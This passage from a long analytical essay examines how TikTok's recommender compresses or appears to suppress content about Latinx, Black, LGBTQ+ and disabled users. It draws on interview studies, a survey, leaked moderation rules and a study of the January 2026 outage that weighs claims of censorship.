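Lutz and Aragon call the wider problem algorithmic identity compression, in which a system merges distinct, overlapping identities into a larger group and loses cultural details that the system and its designers treat as unnecessary. They compare it to image compression, where software discards detail from a photograph, within limits that people find acceptable, so that the file loads faster. They argue that TikTok also gains from speed, since more videos bring more revenue, but that it accepts much greater losses for marginalised groups. They ask who gets to set the limit, given how few Latinx people hold technical jobs.

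Ashley Walker and Michael Ann DeVito earlier described "identity flattening", in which people simplify how they present themselves so that a group will accept them. In compression, the system does the simplifying, possibly without the person's knowledge.

Lutz and Aragon think this happens on TikTok in three ways, one of which involves language. They say TikTok gives each video a single language label, which they call a "codec" (normally a word for software that compresses video). Suppose a Chicana creator tells a story in English and gives the punchline in Spanish. If the label is English, the video may go to people who can't follow the ending, while a Spanish label may send it to everyone TikTok associates with Spanish, whether or not they speak it. An Indigenous language may have no label, so videos in it may not reach its speakers.

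Hashtags merge nationalities when creators tag many countries to reach more people. Lutz and Aragon reproduce the caption of a video about what "we Latinos" are like, which tags 14 places from Honduras to Uruguay, with Mexico tagged twice. In another example, a video only about Mexican Americans has the tags of more than ten countries. Someone who looks up Bolivia may get that video, and the tags don't help a recommender tell Bolivians from Mexicans.

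Popular trends reward stereotypes that viewers already know. The "Hot Cheeto Girl", named after a spicy snack, is a caricature of a loud, rude and unintelligent Latina. Creators copy a successful skit, often with the same sound, and each copy that does well encourages others. All the interviewees disliked the Hot Cheeto Girl skit they saw. The 22-year-old in Portland felt that stereotypes like this had stopped people at school from taking her seriously. The woman in Boston said some of her smartest friends had that kind of personality and were now in graduate school.

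Videos of Latino men doing manual labour got a more mixed response. They reminded seven interviewees of their fathers or other people they loved. The woman in McAllen, Texas, whose words gave the study its title, was proud that people thought of Mexicans as hard workers, but she also wanted people to know how many had degrees. She objected that viewers rarely saw anything else. Removing individual videos wouldn't help much with this, because the problem is the overall selection.

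Lutz and Aragon had no access to the recommender and ran no test accounts. The table separates what they observed from what they inferred.

| Way of compressing | Observed | Inferred |
|---|---|---|
| One language label | People with little Spanish get Spanish videos | TikTok sends videos to users it associates with the labelled language |
| Stacked hashtags | Captions that tag many countries | The recommender treats people from these countries as one audience |
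| Trends | Stereotyped skits in TikTok's search results, which interviewees recognised from their feeds | TikTok shows such skits more because they are popular, so creators make more of them |

Lutz and Aragon cite TikTok's guide to the data it gives outside researchers as their source for the language label. *Query Videos*, part of the same documentation, lists details such as a video's hashtags, region code and speech transcript. The documentation shows what TikTok shares with researchers, but the recommender may use quite different information.

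The inference about hashtags is the best supported, because TikTok (2023) lists them among the factors that shape recommendations, though without giving their weight. According to the same page, a user's language setting has a lower weight, which fits Boeker and Urman's audit. But a user who watches videos in Spanish might be shown more of them whatever her language setting is.

### Mexican by default

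Many interviewees said that Americans treat Mexicans as the "default Latino" and that TikTok's videos repeat this. The 19-year-old from an Ecuadorian family in Minnesota recalled with irritation that her schoolmates had assumed she was Mexican. Seven Mexican interviewees acknowledged that seeing themselves so often was a privilege. But six said it also had a downside, because people who aren't Latinx associated them in particular with being undocumented or uneducated.

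Some users also welcome the merging of groups. The Cuban immigrant in San Jose said that language and food connected him with Mexicans and made him feel part of something larger. Other non-Mexicans said that Mexican videos felt more familiar than much of white American culture. They would lose this if their feeds separated the nationalities perfectly.

A mostly Mexican feed may only reflect a larger supply of Mexican videos. To find out whether TikTok merges nationalities, researchers would need to compare Mexican videos' share of all Latinx videos on TikTok with their share of the Latinx videos shown to, say, Bolivian users who watch Bolivian videos. If the two shares were equal, the Bolivian users' viewing would appear to have no effect. Nobody has published this comparison.

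Afrolatinx and Indigenous users have the most to lose when TikTok merges groups. About 10% of survey respondents (roughly six people) almost never saw Latinx people of their own race, and Lutz and Aragon say this was especially true of Indigenous and Afrolatinx respondents. A 26-year-old Afrolatina in Houston said people kept asking whether both her parents were really Salvadoran. The three Afrolatinx interviewees had to search for videos about people like themselves, and they had faced the same doubt outside TikTok.

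Lutz and Aragon suggest that these problems reinforce one another. If many Latinx viewers don't see Black people as Latinx, they may engage less with Afrolatinx videos. The recommender may then show those videos to fewer Latinx users, who will become even less used to thinking of Black people as Latinx. This is plausible, but the evidence for the first step is indirect. Interviewees tended to leave out faces they saw as Black when asked to choose who best represented an identity, which doesn't mean they would swipe past a video by the same person.

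### One kind of queer person, one kind of Black woman

LGBTQ+ users have described a similar mixture of recognition and insult, and Simpson and Semaan write that the feed creates "contradictory identity spaces" for them. Simpson remembers users having an "Oh, I'm seeing me" moment, the University of Colorado reported. But Simpson later wrote in *Research Statement* that users whose expression of their identity was not white, cisgender, thin and conventionally attractive often struggled to see themselves in the LGBTQ+ people in their feeds.

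Simpson and Semaan call this algorithmic exclusion. In *TikTok*, a set of course notes on the study, Reagle lists two ways it can happen. TikTok may remove people's videos or not share them, or it may show people unwelcome stereotypes and personalities. Users describe the second experience as ending up on the wrong side of TikTok. Lutz and Aragon's interviewees similarly spoke of "different parts of TikTok". This idea is reasonable if a side means a group of people with similar viewing habits, but such groups overlap and have no fixed borders.

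Exclusion and compression both explain why someone may not see herself in videos about a group she belongs to. The Black student found gay TikTok "basically white," and an Afrolatina had a feed full of lighter-skinned Mexicans. In both cases, TikTok recommended videos that matched the user's larger group but not the smaller group within it.

Creators also experience this narrowing. *Why Can't Black Women Just Be?* (Williams, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports interviews with ten Black femme TikTok creators, meaning Black creators who were women or non-binary. The researchers looked for people who thought TikTok had moderated their videos or limited their reach, so the ten were likely to be critical of TikTok. Of 30 applicants, the researchers turned down 20 who either had no such experience or had been making videos for less than six months.

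The creators felt that TikTok allowed them only a few ways of being Black. One said social media put Black women "all in one box", and that they usually became popular there through controversy or drama. A graduate student found videos about "Black excellence" easy to make, but thought the theme could isolate people who "just want to be a person".

Several users thought their appearance affected how well their videos did. A student athlete said she got more likes and followers when she had her lashes, hair and nails done, a look she called "Black Barbie". A creator who covers current events had noticed something similar, though neither makes beauty videos. A third was convinced her graduate school videos did better when she wore a wig or straight hair than when she wore braids. A non-binary creator played up their femininity in videos because it seemed to get them promoted, but looked more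 androgynous offline.

Williams and colleagues conclude that the algorithm steers Black femme creators towards stereotypes. But their interviews can't separate the algorithm's effect from the audience's. The student athlete also said that her followers "just love that look", and followers' tastes would matter even if TikTok showed videos in the order they were posted. The current-events creator said that changing the background helped too, so videos with freshly done hair may also differ in other ways.

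The recommender probably amplifies its audience's preferences. If viewers spend slightly longer on videos with the Barbie look, those videos get higher scores and more viewers, and a creator who tracks her metrics will learn to put on lashes before filming. She then flattens her own identity, in Walker and DeVito's sense, and her viewers see a narrower range of Black women.

### Whether categories or other viewers are to blame

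Lutz and Aragon's explanation relies on categories, such as a language label or a tag for Latinos. But a recommender can group people together without any label by treating those with similar viewing habits as one audience.

In an invented example, 1,000 people usually watch family jokes to the end. Of these, 700 are Latinx and enjoy jokes by people like themselves, while the other 300 like any broad comedy about Latinos. The recommender ranks two new videos for all of them by expected watch time.

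| Video | 700 Latinx viewers | 300 other viewers | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A Mexican creator teases her own uncle | 14 seconds | 6 seconds | 11.6 seconds |
| An outsider plays a drunk *tío* | 8 seconds | 24 seconds | 12.8 seconds |

The recommender ranks the outsider's skit first for everybody, including the 700 people who like it less. This is a kind of compression, but it comes from averaging and involves no ethnic label. If the recommender could tell the two audiences apart, it would rank the creator's own joke first for the 700, by 14 seconds to 8.

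If the recommender averages over a mixed audience, a user who keeps skipping the skits should gradually see fewer of them, because her behavior separates her from the people who enjoy them. Skipping should help much less if the recommender relies on a fixed category such as "Latina". The woman in Seattle saw the skits only "every now and then", which fits averaging slightly better, but also fits TikTok's practice of mixing in unfamiliar videos. Lutz and Aragon didn't record whether the skits became rarer over time.

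The right remedy depends on the cause. Lutz and Aragon propose letting a video have several language labels, which would help only if labels affect who sees it. They also want TikTok to moderate sexualised content about Latinas more strictly, which would help whether or not labels matter. Ungless and colleagues point out that users often call both the moderation system and the recommender "the algorithm". An offensive skit reaches someone only if moderation lets it through and the recommender then ranks it highly.

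### Creators' incentives

Creators' incentives explain why TikTok has so many stereotyped videos to recommend. Lutz and Aragon argue that influencers, including Latinx ones, repeat popular stereotypes because they need views, and that influencers from outside the community have the same reason to copy them. These incentives can't explain why TikTok shows a particular skit to one user and not another.

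Some videos are missing from feeds because creators don't make them. Williams and colleagues asked creators what they would make without the pressure of the algorithm, and many said they would just talk freely or post "weirder things". One hesitated to show her interest in coffee and yoga because she thought white men in Brooklyn dominated those subjects. A Black viewer who would enjoy such videos can't find them by searching more skilfully.

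Creators also act on folk theories, which can affect what their viewers see. Whoever tagged 14 places in one caption presumably believed that more tags bring more views. Some of the Black creators used tags such as #BlackTikTok to reach Black viewers. The current-events creator avoided these tags because she wanted her videos to reach everyone, and wanted people to find it normal to see a Black woman making them. If she is right about how tags work, avoiding them helps her reach other audiences but makes it harder for Black viewers who search for those tags to find her.

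### Watching something because it is upsetting

Interviewees didn't mention that their own viewing might be bringing them more of what upset them, though watch time is one of the strongest signals the recommender gets. The woman in Boston read the comments under the border video, and if it was playing while she read, she was signaling to TikTok that she was interested in it.

Watch time can explain why such videos return but not why the first one appeared. It also seems to explain some kinds of interruption better than others. People often watch bad news to the end because they care about it, and the Boston woman's complaint was mainly about the comments. Someone who struggles with Spanish will probably leave a long Spanish monologue early, so watch time is a less likely reason for her getting more. She may instead be getting them because she watches a lot of bilingual jokes, and other people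 who watch those jokes enjoy the monologues.

Users can't easily avoid sending this signal, because it takes time to recognise an insult. The woman in Seattle cared whether the person playing the drunk uncle was from the community, and she might have to watch most of a skit to find out. By then TikTok has recorded her watch time. But in Kaplan and colleagues' tests, pressing "Not Interested" outweighed even a complete view, so she can still counter the signal after watching.

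## The belief that TikTok hides content about some groups

Users also have theories about videos they don't see. A Black viewer whose feed shows few Black creators may conclude that TikTok is holding those creators' videos back, and a trans creator whose latest video has hardly any views may conclude the same about that video. In this practice, called suppression or shadowbanning, a platform leaves a post up but shows it to few people, usually without telling the person who posted it. According to the University of Michigan's *Shadowbanning* (2024), TikTok, Instagram, Facebook and X have distanced themselves from the practice or denied that it happens on their platforms.

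A user can't easily tell why videos are missing from her feed. If Afrolatinx creators made 1% of the videos TikTok could show her, and TikTok chose at random, the chance of seeing none of them among 100 videos would be 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. Among 300 videos it would be about 5%, so she could reasonably suspect something other than luck. But TikTok doesn't choose at random, and she may not have seen any because of her own viewing history.

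### The identity strainer

For *Algorithmic Folk Theories and Identity*, Karizat and colleagues interviewed 15 US users about person identity (what makes someone a distinct individual, such as their tastes and character) and social identity (membership of a group). The participants saw possible harms in a feed tailored to their person identity. More seriously, they believed that the algorithm actively suppressed content connected with marginalised social groups, defined by race and ethnicity, body size and appearance, disability, class, LGBTQ identity, or political and social justice affiliation.

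The researchers call this belief the Identity Strainer Theory, comparing the algorithm to a kitchen strainer that lets some things through and holds others back. They say that users have "algorithmic privilege" when their identities position them to benefit from the algorithm, and that users without this privilege suffer "algorithmic representational harm" when the algorithm makes people like them disappear from view. They call this disappearance "algorithmic symbolic annihilation", adapting an older term from media research for leaving a group out or trivialising it.

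Suppose a thin dancer and a fat dancer post videos of the same routine, performed equally well, and TikTok shows the thin dancer's video to far more people. The thin dancer has algorithmic privilege, perhaps without knowing it. The fat dancer loses potential viewers, and fat viewers get fewer chances to see someone like themselves dancing.

Fifteen interviews can show that people believe TikTok hides content about some groups, but not whether it does. Algorithmic privilege, as defined, exists only if the algorithm actually favours some people. Some of the representational harm can occur even if the belief is wrong, because a woman who thinks TikTok hides people like her may feel unwanted or stop posting. Ungless and colleagues similarly argue that feeling singled out for suppression is harmful in itself.

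Karizat and colleagues' participants tried to make the algorithm's picture of them match their own. They also resisted suppression by acting individually, acting collectively and changing how they presented themselves. Other studies include examples of all three. The white woman in California who began liking Black creators' videos acted alone. The creator Toxic Chef organised Black women to engage with one another's posts, and some of the Black creators whom Williams and colleagues interviewed changed their hair or make-up for the camera.

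These methods may raise a video's reach whether or not TikTok is suppressing it, because likes, comments and shares raise any video's score. A successful campaign is therefore not evidence that TikTok was suppressing the video.

Users can believe that TikTok hides content about their group even when their own feeds are full of it. Some of the Black users Parfaite studied felt that the algorithm recognised them. TikTok could often show Black creators to a Black viewer who lingers on their videos, but rarely show them to anyone else. The creators would then be right to complain about their reach, even if the viewer was happy with her feed.

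### How creators decide that TikTok is suppressing them

Creators have more evidence than viewers because they can see their view counts. Harris, Johnson and colleagues (2023) interviewed 12 Black TikTok creators for *Honestly, I Think TikTok has a Vendetta Against Black Creators*. All 12 believed some version of the Identity Strainer Theory, based either on other creators' experiences alone or on those and their own.

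Several users had a routine for checking a video that wasn't getting views. One who talks about books waits about five minutes, and if the count is still zero, she tries to copy the video's link. The app may then show, for the first time, that the video is under review. Another tells reviews and shadowbans apart by trying to send someone the link. If the link works, she looks for the video from a second account, and if she can't find it, she concludes that TikTok has shadowbanned her.

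The link test is fairly good, because the app shows that a review is under way, though not why. Checking from a second account shows only that the video is missing, which a technical delay could also cause. Neither test can show that race was a factor, so creators rely on comparison for that. One participant thought viewers would never come across Black creators without searching for them, even when white creators were making the same videos.

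Users also disagreed about the cause. One blamed people, reasoning that algorithms learn from users and users are racist. Another thought that TikTok wanted Black creators to joke, sing and dance but not to talk about race, and that it had banned some who discussed police violence in 2020. In June of that year, TikTok apologised to Black creators who had felt "unsafe, unsupported, or suppressed". With this wording, TikTok acknowledged how they felt without saying that it had suppressed anyone.

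Some of the creators' theories about suppression had nothing to do with identity. One thought TikTok held back videos that mentioned Instagram or YouTube. Another saw her views halve after she joined the Creator Fund, TikTok's scheme for paying popular accounts, and said this happened to everyone "no matter what race you are". Creators can therefore blame the same drop in views on race, mentioning a rival platform or joining a payment scheme, depending on what they were doing at the time.

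In 2021, the Black creator Ziggi Tyler showed that TikTok rejected phrases such as "Black Lives Matter" in his profile for advertisers as inappropriate but accepted "white supremacy". His test was good evidence because he could change the words and see the result immediately, but it was evidence about a text filter, not the recommender. Mistakes by filters are a plausible cause of the wider problem. *Disproportionate Removals and Differing Content Moderation Experiences* (Haimson, Delmonaco and colleagues, 2021) found that Black and trans users of several platforms reported losing posts about their own experiences, even though the posts followed the rules or fell into grey areas.

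Creators who worry about suppression may also have reason to fear going viral. One participant in Harris and colleagues' study said his videos about racist killings did well mainly when they reached hostile people, whose comments spread the videos further. In a 2022 study, Michael Ann DeVito describes an algorithmic "trap of visibility" facing transfeminine TikTok creators. They need the feed to find other trans people, but a video that spreads widely also reaches people who will harass them.

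### A survey of 627 users

Interviews with people who have grievances can't establish how common those grievances are. Ungless and colleagues surveyed 627 people in the UK, recruited through a paid survey site, who had posted on TikTok at least once. Only 12.8% said TikTok had removed something of theirs, and 14.1% thought it had suppressed something. About half of those who reported one also reported the other.

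The two figures measure different things because TikTok typically gives a reason when it removes a video, but users have to infer suppression. The questionnaire gave a video with very few views as an example of what might indicate suppression, so the 14.1% is the share of people who had taken low views as a sign of it. About a third of the people who ticked "Other" when asked what kind of content was suppressed weren't sure why it had happened.

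The results by ethnicity show why the difference matters.

| Ethnic group | Respondents | Reported removal | Suspected suppression |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 511 | 12.3% | 12.5% |
| Asian | 45 | 13.3% | 20% |
| Black | 45 | 11.1% | 20% |
| Mixed or multiple | 21 | 28.6% | 33.3% |

Black respondents reported content removal about as often as white respondents but were considerably more likely to suspect suppression. Ungless and colleagues suggest that the suspicions may be unfounded, or that TikTok may prefer to suppress marginalised creators' videos rather than remove them because suppression is harder to prove. The survey can't show which is right, and the groups are small, with the 20% for Black respondents representing nine people.

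Straight people and people without disabilities were less likely to report removal or suppression, though straight men were an exception. Half of the men who reported a removal said the removed content included material that some people might find offensive, so similar rates of removal may reflect different treatment. A man whose crude joke is removed may accept that it broke the rules, but a disabled woman whose video about using a wheelchair is removed has no such explanation. Identity was a weak predictor overall, as the statistical models accounted for only about 5 or 6% of the variation in who reported these experiences.

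People's beliefs about censorship didn't closely match their own experiences. No nonbinary respondent reported losing a post about social justice, yet nonbinary respondents were more convinced than men that the algorithm censors such posts. Ungless and colleagues suggest that people also form these beliefs from other users' stories, other platforms, life offline and what is missing from their feeds.

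The belief was also milder than the interviews suggest. On a five-point scale where 3 is neutral, trans respondents' average agreement that TikTok's algorithm censors at least some posts about minority experiences was 3.79, compared with 3.31 for other respondents. When asked why TikTok might censor posts that broke no rules, respondents agreed most strongly (4.05) that other users had reported the posts. Some creators in Harris and colleagues' study also described groups of users getting videos removed through repeated reports. On this theory, prejudiced users can use TikTok's reporting tools against a creator even if the algorithm doesn't filter out content about particular groups.

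Ungless and colleagues warn against using their results to claim that a group isn't harmed. They got little data from people with experience of censorship, and they admit that the word "censorship" may have affected the answers.

### The rules that journalists published

For a time, TikTok did hide videos by some groups on purpose. In December 2019, the German site Netzpolitik published *TikTok curbed reach for people with disabilities*, in which Köver and Reuter reported on leaked moderation rules. Under these rules, moderators had to limit the reach of videos by people who seemed "highly vulnerable to cyberbullying", such as people with autism, Down syndrome or facial disfigurement. Moderators had about half a minute to decide whether someone fitted this description.

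A video marked "Risk 4" was visible only in the country where the user had uploaded it, which in Germany meant a possible audience of 5.5 million people instead of a billion. Moderators used the mark "Auto R" for people whom TikTok considered especially vulnerable. Once a video with this mark passed a certain number of views, the system stopped recommending it in the For You feed but left it on the creator's profile, which is what users mean by a shadowban.

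TikTok also kept a list of 24 "special users" whose videos automatically got the second mark. Some were disabled, some were fat, and many had a rainbow flag in their profile or described themselves as lesbian, gay or non-binary.

In March 2020, The Intercept's *TikTok Told Moderators to Suppress Posts by “Ugly” People and the Poor* published another set of rules. These kept videos out of the For You feed if the person in them had an "abnormal body shape", "too many wrinkles" or a beer belly, or if the setting was a slum or a run-down house, where moderators were to look for cracks in the wall. A separate document set out penalties for livestreams, including bans for endangering "national honor".

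TikTok told Netzpolitik that its rules had been an early attempt to prevent bullying and were never meant to last. It later admitted that reducing these users' visibility was "wrong", the Gazette reported. Its spokesman gave The Intercept the same explanation and said the rules were out of use before The Intercept obtained them. The explanation fits Netzpolitik's documents but not The Intercept's, which warn that unattractive videos could put off new users and don't mention bullying. The Intercept's sources said both documents it obtained were in use until at least late 2019.

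The next table compares these documents with the groups that Karizat and colleagues' participants thought TikTok filtered out.

| Group | Evidence from documents and TikTok's own statements |
|---|---|
| Disabled people | Written rules limiting their reach |
| Body size and appearance | Written rules, and fat users on the list of 24 |
| Class | Written rules against slums and shabby homes |
| LGBTQ people | Several on the list of 24, though neither report quotes a rule limiting the reach of LGBTQ people in general |
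| Political and social justice groups | Penalties for some political speech in livestreams |
| Race and ethnicity | No such rule in either report; an apology in 2020 to Black creators who felt suppressed |

The participants' list looks quite accurate for 2019, and users weren't being paranoid. The study came out in October 2021, so they may already have known about the reports, which would make the match less impressive. The match is weakest for race, the subject of most of the theories discussed here. Filters and audiences could still disadvantage Black creators without a written rule, but the leaks are not evidence that TikTok ordered this.

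These rules are also not evidence about today's TikTok, which says it has replaced them. But TikTok may still have considered people's looks after the change. MPR News' *Inside the TikTok documents* (2024) reported on internal documents about boosting "attractive" people. A recommender can favour such people without moderators judging their appearance.

View counts are a poor guide to whether a creator is under such a limit. Annika, a 21-year-old dancer on the list of 24, learned that she was on it only when the journalists contacted her. Two of her videos had gone viral about a year earlier, bringing her thousands of followers. By the time she heard about the list, she had gained another 4,000 in a few weeks and wondered whether TikTok had lifted the limit. Creators have little reason to suspect a limit while their audience is growing, and after a bad week they may suspect one that doesn't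 exist.

### The outage of January 2026

Far more people suspected TikTok of suppressing content after its US business changed hands on 22 January 2026, in the same week as the alarm over its privacy policy. Within days, some people who posted about politics saw zero views. Creators said the problem was especially bad for videos about Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) in Minneapolis. The California state senator Scott Wiener wrote that TikTok was "now state-controlled media", according to Reason (2026). A hashtag about TikTok censorship spread on X, and Governor Gavin Newsom called for an investigation.

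People who suspected censorship could point to a motive, since the investors included Oracle, whose chairman is an ally of President Trump, and to a date when things seemed to change. TikTok's new owners blamed a power outage at a US data centre. Social Media Today's *Is TikTok already censoring some topics* reported their statement that technical problems had temporarily caused some people to see "0" views or likes. A creator who took a zero as a sign of suppression, as Harris and colleagues' participants did, could have been looking at a display error.

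A writer for UnHerd (2026) checked by searching for a subject that TikTok was supposedly hiding, and found plenty of videos. But videos criticising ICE seemed to have fewer views than expected for such a big news story, even on large accounts, and the writer asked why the fault seemed to affect politics most. A comparison with other subjects would have helped answer this. In a television interview carried by WHYY, the journalist Jacob Ward said that cooks and makeup artists had also been unable to post for a time. A cook whose video fails to post has no reason to think the government is behind it, so her complaint is less likely to spread.

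Benjamin Guinaudeau and seven co-authors made the comparison systematically in Good Authority's *Was there censorship on TikTok after the U.S. takeover?* (2026). They tracked public posts from 1 to 29 January that mentioned ICE or the names of Alex Pretti and Renee Good, whom federal agents had killed in Minneapolis. They also tracked posts that mentioned "trump", "epstein" (for the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein), and two words with no political meaning, "recipe" and "oscar". The analysis covered more than 100,000 videos.

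Posts on every subject dropped almost to zero on 25 January, the day of the reported outage. If the new owners had blocked posts about ICE, those posts should have fallen while posts about recipes continued as usual. The ICE, Pretti and Good posts recovered about 24 hours later, and there was no large drop when the ownership changed three days before the outage. Total views fell and rebounded in the same way for political and non-political words. A severe winter storm was cutting power across the mid-Atlantic and the South that weekend, and Oracle has data centres in the affected area.

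This is strong evidence against the claim that TikTok stopped people from posting about ICE in general. It is much weaker evidence about subtler changes, as Guinaudeau and colleagues acknowledge. They couldn't rule out that TikTok had hidden a small number of posts, or had suppressed anti-Trump posts on these subjects while other posts replaced them in the count. They looked at only a few keywords and had no access to private messages, where users said the word "Epstein" was being blocked. They also couldn't see anyone's For You feed, so they couldn't directly test the complaint that feeds had become less political.

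Suppose videos mentioning ICE get 100 million views a day, and 2 million of those views go to the videos most critical of ICE, made by 50 creators. If TikTok hid all 50 creators, the total would fall by 2%, which would be hard to distinguish from ordinary daily changes. Those creators would lose their whole audience and would be right to say that TikTok was suppressing them, but nobody could confirm it from the total.

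A TikTok spokeswoman said the company had not changed its algorithm since the new investors took over, according to Michigan Public's *Researchers say no evidence of TikTok censorship, but they remain wary* (2026). Guinaudeau replied that TikTok could say almost anything about changes to the algorithm and "we can't verify it". Later evidence hasn't settled whether the algorithm changed. In May, Senator Markey's office was still complaining that the joint venture had disclosed little about retraining the recommender, so the situation may have changed since late January.

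The researchers also worry about the effect of false accusations. If people will accuse a company of pleasing the government whatever it does, the company loses less by actually doing so, which they call the "Suspect's Dividend". This worry is reasonable, but accusations can also make companies answer questions, especially when they are backed by evidence. TikTok admitted that its treatment of disabled and LGBTQ+ users had been wrong only after journalists with documents exposed it.

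### Why users can't settle it, and what data would help

The belief that TikTok suppresses content about some groups is hard to refute because nearly any result can be made to fit it. Users can take a low view count as a sign that TikTok is hiding a video, and explain a high one by supposing that TikTok let the video through to attract hateful comments or lifted the limit after people complained. The belief is also hard to confirm, because a low view count can have several causes and TikTok holds most of the evidence that would distinguish them.

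| Possible cause of low views | What would show it |
|---|---|
| A moderator or filter limited the video | The marks on the video, with the reason and date |
| The recommender expected people to skip it | Its predictions for similar videos by different creators |
| Viewers did skip it | How many people saw it, who they were and how long they watched |
| A technical fault | Posts and views on unrelated subjects at the same time |

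Creators can see a little of this in the app's statistics, which one of Harris and colleagues' participants used to find out whether her views came from the For You feed or from followers. Outsiders can easily check only the last row, which is the one Guinaudeau and colleagues could test.

The second and third causes are particularly hard to separate from prejudice. Ungless and colleagues point out that a recommender could learn to hold back LGBTQ+ creators' videos because similar videos have had hostile reactions. TikTok could then truthfully deny having a rule against these creators, but they would still lose viewers because of who they are. The creator who said that algorithms learn from racist people was describing the same process. Whether this counts as suppression depends partly on how the word is defined. For the person affected, that matters less than whether TikTok could detect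 the pattern and correct it.

Users can partly test these suspicions by working together. University of Michigan researchers describe "collaborative algorithm investigation", in which users test one another's suspicions of shadowbanning and report what they find. If ten friends search for a video that seems to be missing and all of them find it, TikTok probably hasn't hidden it completely. But they can't tell from a search whether TikTok is recommending the video less in people's feeds.

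Audits can detect patterns that no individual would notice. *TikTok's recommendations skewed towards Republican content during the 2024 U.S. presidential race* (2025) reports an audit that found this skew using test accounts, before TikTok changed owners. Researchers could do something similar for creators by using many accounts to upload pairs of videos that differ only in a phrase such as "Black" or "trans", then comparing how many people TikTok shows each video to. They would need many pairs because views vary so much by chance, and the test would cover only the differences they included.

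Guinaudeau and colleagues want platforms to let outside researchers study their recommender systems. The most useful data for testing suspicions about identity would be a random sample of videos, with records of which ones TikTok had limited and how many people it had shown each one to. Researchers could then check whether TikTok limited videos about being Black or trans more often than other videos that broke no rules. They would still have to decide which videos are about a group, and TikTok would have to include limits imposed by the recommender as well as by moderators. If the records showed no difference, that would reassure people only if they believed the records were complete. Anupam Chander, a law professor at Georgetown University, told the public radio network NPR that welcoming academic researchers would be one way for the new owners to show political neutrality.

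Individual users need something simpler, such as a notice when TikTok limits a video, with a reason they can dispute. Harris and colleagues' participants got no such notice even for an ordinary review. With one, a creator whose video had failed could tell whether a moderator or filter had limited it without keeping a second account to check.
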